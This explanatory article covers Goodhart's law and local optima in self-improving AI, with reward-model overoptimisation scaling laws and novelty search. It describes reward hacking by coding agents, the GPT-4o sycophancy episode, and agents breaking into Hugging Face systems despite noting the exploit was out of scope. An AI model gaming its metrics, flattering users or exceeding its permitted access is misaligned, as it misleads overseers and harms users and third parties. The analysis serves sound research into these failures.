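# Goodhart's law and local optima in self-improving AI systems

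## Goodhart's law, local optima and the self-improvement loop

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone uses it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to school tests, citation counts and artificial intelligence. In the mathematics of search, a local optimum is a design that scores higher than every design one small change away, although better designs exist further off.

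A self-improving AI system usually consists of a large language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) and the software around it. It proposes a change to itself, runs the changed version on some tasks and keeps the change if the score goes up. The score is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, which is what people actually want. This process can fail through Goodhart's law, where the score climbs while the true objective stagnates or declines, or through a local optimum, where the search stalls and the score stops climbing. The usual remedies for a stalled search make the system try more candidates, including more unusual ones, which creates more chances for a candidate to score well without advancing the true objective. It is an open question whether a remedy for one failure has to worsen the other.

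### From monetary targets to a general law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made his remark in 1975 at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Central banks had begun to steer inflation by setting targets for the money supply. According to *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways to count the money in an economy) that had moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the aggregates chosen as targets had fared worst. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

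The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is shorter and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point in the 1970s, now known as Campbell's law: the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor.

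### Four ways for a metric to fail

None of these sayings gives a mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four. In its setup, someone cares about a goal *G* but cannot observe it, so they select whatever scores above some threshold on a metric *M*.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. For example, if a system tries a hundred prompts on a short quiz and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that prompt's lead comes from lucky guesses.

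In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits. In AI, a judging model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better, and then overrate the enormously long answers that a search produces.

Causal failures occur when someone intervenes to raise the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a coding agent might find that reliable software projects contain many tests and add hundreds of trivial ones.

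In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals acts on its knowledge of the metric. A coding agent rewarded for each passed test might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy metric without a matching gain in the true objective.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional variant in this list does not feel like what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection has some force, because Goodhart's monetary relationships collapsed, whereas a noisy metric still points in the right direction. But noise affects nearly every metric and its effects are easy to calculate, so the regressional variant is a good baseline for the others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional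 and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Statistics can in principle correct for known noise, but a sharp change outside the observed range is much harder to anticipate.

### A worked example of selection on a noisy score

Suppose every candidate change has a true quality *G* and a measurement error *ξ*, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric is their sum, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

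The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The best of 100 candidates therefore scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55 on the metric. Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the sum on equal terms, so each accounts on average for half of any total. About 1.77 of the winner's score is real, and the other 1.77 is luck. The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates:

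| Candidates tried | Winner's average score | Part that is real | Best true quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Selecting with the noisy metric is inefficient here but does no harm. A candidate picked at random has an average quality of 0, compared with 1.77 for the winner, and the gain keeps growing with the number of candidates. A perfect metric would have given a winner with a quality of 2.51 from the same hundred candidates. Matching that with the noisy metric takes roughly 3,000 candidates.

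This result depends on the shape of the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the effect of stricter selection on *M*. With normal noise, the metric becomes less informative about quality among the top candidates, but only very slowly. They then gave the noise a heavy tail, so that enormous errors, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve, and let the true quality lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In this case, the average quality of the selected candidates first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up back at the average of the unselected pool. This happens because, beyond a certain point, an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error, which is as likely for a bad candidate as for a good one. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. By their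 rule of thumb for heavy-tailed noise, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates can backfire even when the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a similar split in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of true quality and has a light enough tail, stricter selection raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling. If the error's tail is much heavier than that of quality, the end result is no better than no optimisation. They also examined two reward models (models that learn to score answers from human preferences) and found scores consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring. However, researchers have measured quality rising and then falling in language models optimised against a learned reward.

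If the error is independent of a candidate's quality, a better candidate never has a smaller chance of coming first, so the winner cannot be worse on average than a random pick. It can be worse only if the error depends on quality, which can happen in the extremal, causal and adversarial variants. Dependence alone is not enough, however. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that, in their setting, dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error both have light tails.

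In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 settings for a content recommender and scored each with a metric that underestimated how far the recommended content shifts a user's tastes. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction across the pool, but the setting with the highest metric score, 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction. The best setting in the pool would have scored 56,539 on true satisfaction.

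### The self-improvement loop

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, offer a compact formal description of a self-improving agent, an agent being a language model that acts through tools over many steps. They write its configuration at time *t* as a pair (*θ*, *Σ*). Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and *Σ* for everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many engineers call this surrounding part the harness. One step of self-improvement is then

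*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ ; *E*),

where *E* is the signal that the agent produces by running on some tasks, and *U* is the rule that turns this signal, together with the current and earlier versions, into a lasting change. The word "lasting" matters. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, likewise require a persistent change that grows out of the agent's own experience. A chatbot that adapts to its user and forgets everything afterwards does not qualify.

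In practice a round goes roughly like this:

1. The current version works through a set of tasks and leaves a record of what it did.
2. An evaluator turns the record into a score. It may be a test suite, a trained model, a language model acting as judge, or a person.
3. The system reads the record and proposes a change to itself.
4. The changed version works through the tasks and receives its own score.
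5. A selection rule decides whether the changed version replaces the current one, goes into a store of versions for later use, or is of no further interest.
6. The next round starts from whichever version the rule picks.

The system can retrain its weights on examples it has produced, reword its prompts, reorganise its memory, or write a new tool. It can also edit the harness code, including the code that proposes the next change. Ren and colleagues describe updating the weights as slower but more stable than changing the harness, which is easier to undo.

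Everything in the loop depends on step 2. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself, where some evaluator defines "better". Nearly all the surveyed work improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. This dependence is not new. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb but relied heavily for its success on a user who read the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

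Noise is also more dangerous in a loop than the worked example suggests. The example used a random candidate as the baseline, but a loop compares candidates with the version it already runs, and most changes to a working program make it worse. Suppose the same 100 candidates are on average 3 points worse than the current version, which the metric happens to score correctly. The winner then scores 0.55 points above the current version but is actually 1.23 points worse. A loop that keeps every apparent improvement will adopt it. The simplest protection is to measure the winner again on fresh tasks, where its luck does not carry over. A held-out evaluation, a test that the system being improved never sees, works on this principle. Without such a check, the losses can add up. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted step can raise a time-limited score while the true score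 falls.

### Hill climbing and local optima

The simplest selection rule keeps a change only if the score improves. *Rehearse* (2026), a paper on automated machine-learning research, describes a basic loop that proposes a modification, runs a full training job, and then applies this rule. Computer scientists call this hill climbing because it resembles a walker in fog who steps only uphill and reaches a summit, though not necessarily the highest one.

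A self-improvement loop that keeps only changes that raise the score can get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose design A is an agent that does all its work in a single process and scores 40. Design B splits the agent into a planner and a worker, and the score drops to 38 because the two spend effort on messages to each other. Design C puts several workers under the planner and scores 60. The planner has to exist before workers can be added under it, so the loop can only get from A to C through B. It rejects B for scoring lower than A, so it never reaches C, however many rounds it runs.

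A self-improvement loop can escape a local optimum in several ways. The rule for accepting changes can occasionally allow one that slightly lowers the score. The system can propose larger changes, but then it has many more to search, since 200 possible single edits make 19,900 possible pairs. Or the loop can keep an archive of earlier versions from which later changes may start, as a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

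When a search stalls, the score stops improving. This might mean that the design is close to the best possible, but someone will probably ask why. A misleading score is harder to notice because it keeps improving, as it would if the system were getting better. If the log records only the metric, studying it will not reveal the problem.

The remedies for a stall all increase the optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for high scores. In the table above, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the contribution of luck to the winner's score from 1.77 to 2.72 points. With well-behaved noise this is acceptable, because real quality rises by the same amount. But a larger search is also more likely to find a loophole. If one proposal in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a search over 100 proposals has a 1% chance of finding such an exploit, and a search over 10,000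 has a 63% chance. The exploit will then probably win, because by definition it scores very high.

Better measurement is the obvious remedy for a misleading score, but under a strict rule it can also make a stall more likely. Suppose the scores of 40 for design A and 38 for design B are true pass rates, and the loop estimates each from its own random sample of 100 tasks. Chance will put B ahead of A more than a third of the time. When that happens, the loop accepts B by mistake and can then reach C. A more accurate evaluator would prevent the mistake and leave the loop stuck at A.

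### Judgement and coherence

Scores omit different qualities depending on the task, but judgement and coherence are especially easy to miss. Judgement means deciding what to try, when to doubt a result and when to stop. Coherence means the parts of a piece of work fit together so that the whole does its job.

Judgement is hard to score because an evaluator normally sees the result of a choice but never the results of the alternatives. A sensible experiment can fail and a foolish one can succeed, so it may take many experiments to tell good judgement from bad. Some good decisions, such as abandoning a line of work early, leave nothing to grade. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a system's opinion of its own work, the weakest, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking. But a stronger checker does not help with what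 they call "choosing what deserves evaluation at all". They cite an essay in which the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. Judgement can also deteriorate as the score rises. *Rehearse* describes a "confidence cliff", in which a loop's choice of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as the loop accumulates successes.

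A simpler reason most tests miss coherence is that they tend to examine parts. A program with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and more than a million possible combinations, and no test suite covers them all. Even a single part can work well alone but poorly in the full system, so *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a check that inserts code tuned for speed in isolation into real training runs. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), about a codebase that AI agents maintain in a continuous cycle, warns of agents that optimise a proxy metric while the product gets worse in ways nobody measures. Its remedy is to hold the agents to a written specification instead of a metric. This probably helps, since a specification can describe the product as a whole. But somebody still has to check the product against the specification, and if the check is one test per requirement,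 the agents can again pass every test with parts that do not work together.

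## What happens when a model is optimised against a learned reward

Some qualities, such as helpfulness, can't be checked with a unit test, and paying people to grade every answer would cost too much. AI developers therefore train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the preferred answers higher. Its score then serves as the proxy metric for what people would have preferred. A reward model takes little compute to run, so a search can query it millions of times, which makes it convenient for studying what optimisation pressure does to the true objective.

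### How far selection moves a model

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers, scoring them all and keeping the top one. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the answering model's weights over many steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, best-of-64 sampling beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web. This may be partly because the model visits many more websites over 64 attempts.

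Researchers usually measure how much a model has been optimised by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the optimised one. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after optimisation to its probability before, averaged over the answers that the optimised model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

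For best-of-*n* sampling there is an exact formula:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula follows from ranking the original model's answers by score, from *u* = 0 for the worst to *u* = 1 for the best. Keeping the best of *n* multiplies the probability of an answer at rank *u* by *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/*n*, so the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

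For *n* = 100 the result is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Reaching 5.9 nats takes 1,000 candidates, and reaching 10 takes about 60,000. Best-of-*n* is a mild form of optimisation, since each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 2.3 nats. With reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality started to fall.

### The rise and fall of true quality

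Finding that turning point takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

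The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score *R*:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* governs the initial climb and *β* governs the eventual decline. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

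Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks: *d* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-*n*, and *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at 0.8 standard deviations of the gold score when *d* = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 candidates. Increasing to 1,000 candidates loses only about 5% of that gain, and eliminating it entirely would take about 24 million.

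Reinforcement learning leaves much less room for error. Its curve returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance, whatever the coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows in proportion to the steps. A developer who trains for about 2.7 times the optimal number of steps could therefore end up with a model no better than the one they started with, even though its proxy score is higher.

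Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the peak came later and was higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, the reward models did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially. Increasing the size of the optimised model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

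Independent normal noise cannot make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the search reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

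A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because it prevented the decline only by limiting how far the model was optimised. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

Training a new reward model on fresh human comparisons at intervals should, in theory, improve the result. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances from each round add up, splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds adds *βd* log *k* to the final gold score. The search could then go further before quality falls, but every round would need new comparisons. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve and did not test it.

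### What later work confirmed and changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in newer training methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's judgments are used to measure true quality. Correcting for answer length, the best-known loophole, did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

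Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

The argument treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Moving the model by *K* nats then cannot raise average quality by more than *σ*√(2*K*), however good the reward model is, which accounts for the square-root rise in the earlier curves. The number of comparisons sets a second limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2*M*, and the best of many normal draws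 improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80% for √*M* and 57% for *M*. Plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Under the √log *M* formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak gold score by about 40%.

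The rule also indicates how much search is safe, because the allowed KL should grow with log *M*. Best-of-*n* sampling uses about log *n* nats, so trying ten times as many candidates requires roughly ten times as many comparisons. A self-improvement loop that scales up its search to escape a local optimum, without updating its learned evaluator, will eventually exceed what the evaluator's data can support. As in the 2022 experiments, the labels came from a model rather than people, so any difference between what people choose and what they want would add further error.

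### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect a rise followed by a fall. In its model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute makes people better off but uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system improves the proxy until the proxy reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, its best possible value.

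Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further, so the process would not have converged.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then drives true utility below any given level, whichever optimisation algorithm the system uses. The typical cause is diminishing returns, where further improvements to a measured attribute are no longer worth the losses in other attributes.

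Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to divide between making a program faster and making it more readable. The program's true value is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on readability, but the proxy counts only speed.

| Hours on speed (the proxy) | Hours on readability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

From a start at 2 and 8, optimising for speed is a real improvement until the hours are equal, and everything after that is a loss. The floor determines how the story ends. If some rule guarantees three hours of readability, the search stops at 7 and 3, with a value of 21, which is still better than the start. With a guarantee of one hour, it ends at 9. (The theorem's unlimited loss appears if utility is the logarithm of the product, which has no lower bound as readability approaches zero.)

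Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes, which guarantees that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But in this example, fixing readability at eight hours leaves only two for speed, so the agent is stuck at a value of 16 when 25 is possible. The same rule would leave some room to improve if there were unused resources, or several measured attributes to trade against each other.

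The other remedy is for a person to keep revising the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that matter most per unit of resource at that moment. In the example, the person would ask for speed at first, then stop the agent when speed and readability have five hours each. This avoids both failures, but the person has to assess how readable the program is, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. The guarantee also requires that the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with how fast the person can react.

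### Errors with heavy tails

Even a proxy that omits nothing can fail if its errors have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting KL divergence, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, does not prevent this failure. Some optimised models within the limit still get an arbitrarily high proxy score while being no more useful than the original model.

Suppose that, for any large number *r*, one answer in *r*² has a proxy score above *r*. Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. Changing the model so that one answer in a thousand comes from this group raises the average proxy score by about a thousand or more. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02 nats, because 999 answers in a thousand are the same as before. If the huge scores are errors, the answers that receive them are of ordinary quality and the model has not improved.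 If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalises making very rare answers common more heavily. The paper proves that this prevents unlimited inflation of the proxy for a class of moderately heavy tails, but that class does not include the power law in this example.

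The risk from heavy-tailed errors in a self-improvement loop depends on the score. A pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot have a heavy tail. A speed-up factor has no upper limit, so a timing bug that records a run as almost instantaneous would produce an error large enough to dominate the search.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

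OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In the terms of the theorem above, the proxy now gave more weight to approval and less to candour.

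Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff try each new model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and no pre-launch evaluation tracked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

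The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had trained the model on. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on those ratings whether or not its answers are good for users.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give early feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative judgements, even when A/B test results are good.

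That last commitment is the most significant, because it lets human judgement veto a change that scores well. It could also stall progress if people use the veto too freely. Any substantial change to a model's personality will probably feel off to somebody, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often such hunches are right.

### Acemoglu's case for narrower tasks and simpler metrics

The economist Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, regards sycophancy as one symptom of a wider problem. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train their models on imperfect metrics such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. They do this for coding, then legal work, then mathematics, adjusting the weights of the whole model each time. Acemoglu suspects that each round adds a capability but may distort the rest in unforeseeable ways, a form of overfitting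 that he calls "distorted intelligence". He concedes that nobody can be sure of this.

Acemoglu's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing their assigned tasks. One agent noted in its reasoning log that the exploit was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Acemoglu wants companies to confine models to clearly defined domains and to use simpler metrics that are harder to game.

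The problem with the second half of this proposal is that simple metrics are often easy to game. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives the example of programmers who write long, repetitive code when their productivity is judged by lines of code. Thumbs-up ratings are also a very simple metric, and they contributed to the GPT-4o episode. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains this pattern. A simpler metric usually leaves out more of what people want, and optimisation takes resources from whatever is left out.

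The same theorem is more favourable to narrower tasks, because a metric can cover a larger share of the attributes that matter. Drafting a contract, for example, involves fewer such attributes than advising someone about their life. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) objects to restricting AI to such tasks. He replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that "walls on use" would stop the experimentation through which people discover what AI is good for. He argues that most present uses would never have come about under such restrictions, and he would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with the distortions of people.

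The GPT-4o episode somewhat supports Gans, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could restore the old model. The Hugging Face break-in supports him less, because restoring an older model does not undo a break-in. Confinement therefore seems most justified where mistakes are hard to reverse. Elsewhere, it may keep AI development as a whole from getting worse but also from improving, as fixing readability at eight hours did with the coding agent.

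## Novelty search and the maze in which following the score fails

A search can fail even when its score measures success perfectly. If the path to the best design passes through designs that score worse, a search that follows the score will turn away from that path. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a move in the wrong direction.

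The designs along such a path are stepping stones, valuable for what they lead to. In the earlier coding-agent example, the planner-and-worker design B scored slightly worse than design A but was the only way to reach the much better design C. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to recognise the stepping stones in advance. A search that occasionally accepts a lower score can cross a small dip, but they argue that it will still fail if dips are everywhere, because it is guided by the same misleading score.

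### The maze

In the main experiment, a simulated robot has a fixed time to drive through a maze to a goal. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacles, and four more show the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, searches for a network that can drive the robot to the goal. It starts with very small networks, breeds new ones from the highest-scoring networks with random changes, and gradually adds neurons and connections.

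The ordinary score, or fitness, is

*f* = *b* − *d*,

where *d* is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive. In an open field this would be an ideal score, since every step towards the goal raises it. But the maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal. A robot in one of them finishes close to the goal with a wall in between, and scores well. The real route goes the long way round, so a robot that manages only part of it can finish further away and score worse. Lehman and Stanley built a medium map and a hard map, and the hard one requires the search to pass through much lower scores.

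Only a robot at the goal gets the top score, so the score can't be gamed, but it is a poor guide to reaching the goal.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for doing something new. A round goes like this:

1. Each network drives the robot, and the search records a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what the robot did. In the maze, this is the position where the robot finished.
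2. The search compares this position with those of the current population and of an archive of past behaviours, and finds the *k* nearest. Lehman and Stanley used *k* = 15.
3. The robot's novelty is its average distance from these neighbours, *ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*), where *μᵢ* is the *i*th nearest neighbour and dist is the squared straight-line distance.
4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive. This archive is only a record for comparison, which discourages the search from returning to places it has already visited.
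5. The networks with the highest novelty reproduce, with random changes.
6. The search checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

Suppose one robot finishes in a dead end, 2 units from each of its 15 nearest neighbours, and another finishes in an empty corridor, 10 units from each of its own. Their novelty scores are 4 and 100. The second robot's network reproduces first, even if that robot finished three times as far from the goal as the first. As more robots reach the corridor, finishing there becomes less novel, and the search starts to favour robots that finish elsewhere.

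### Results on the two maps

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per map, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, each of which was one network's attempt at the maze. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores.

| Map | Basis of selection | Runs solved | Average evaluations to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Distance to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
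| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Distance to goal | 3 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | – |

On the hard map, following the score worked no better than choosing parents at random. The settings were otherwise identical, so the failure came from the score and not from NEAT. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition with established ones, but this did not prevent the failure. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for distance to goal on the hard map as four, which does not change the conclusion.

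Novelty search had a smaller but still clear advantage when the task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, its robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when robots were scored on distance walked. Early on, the distance score favours robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is a dead end for learning to walk.

### What happens without the outer walls

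Novelty search can solve the maze without trying every possible network because many different networks finish in the same place, and the walls limit how many places there are. To test the effect of the walls, Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard map so that robots could drive out into open space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the distance score solved it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference.

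This failure is a case of Goodhart's law. Lehman and Stanley use novelty "as a proxy for stepping stones", and it is a good proxy inside the closed maze, because a robot has to learn to avoid walls to reach anywhere new. On the open map, a robot can keep scoring high on novelty by driving away in a slightly different direction each time. Ignoring the objective removes the local optimum in the old score, but the search now depends on a new proxy.

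Novelty search usually worked with both detailed and crude descriptors. Recording the robot's position at 200 moments, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, did no significant harm. Recording only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot finished in made the search about three times slower. However, using the fitness score itself as the descriptor cut the success rate to 11 of 40. All positions at the same distance from the goal then count as the same behaviour, so a robot on the right route may not count as novel if other robots have reached a dead end equally far from the goal.

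### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Quality-diversity methods address this by searching for the best design of each of many different kinds. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known of these methods, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The intervals form a grid of cells, or niches, and each cell keeps only the highest-scoring design found so far whose features fall within it.

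The algorithm first places some random designs in the grid. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random, whatever its occupant's score.
2. Copy the occupant with a random change.
3. Measure the new design's features and score.
4. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the current occupant scores lower. Otherwise discard it.

The coding agent from the earlier example shows why this helps. Suppose the only feature is the number of processes the agent runs, which gives a grid of three cells:

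| Round | Parent | New design | One process | Two processes | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A, scoring 40 | A (40) | empty | empty |
| 1 | A | A with a worse prompt, scoring 37 | A (40) | empty | empty |
| 2 | A | B, planner and worker, scoring 38 | A (40) | B (38) | empty |
| 3 | B | C, planner and several workers, scoring 60 | A (40) | B (38) | C (60) |
| 4 | C | D, C's prompts in a single process, scoring 47 | D (47) | B (38) | C (60) |

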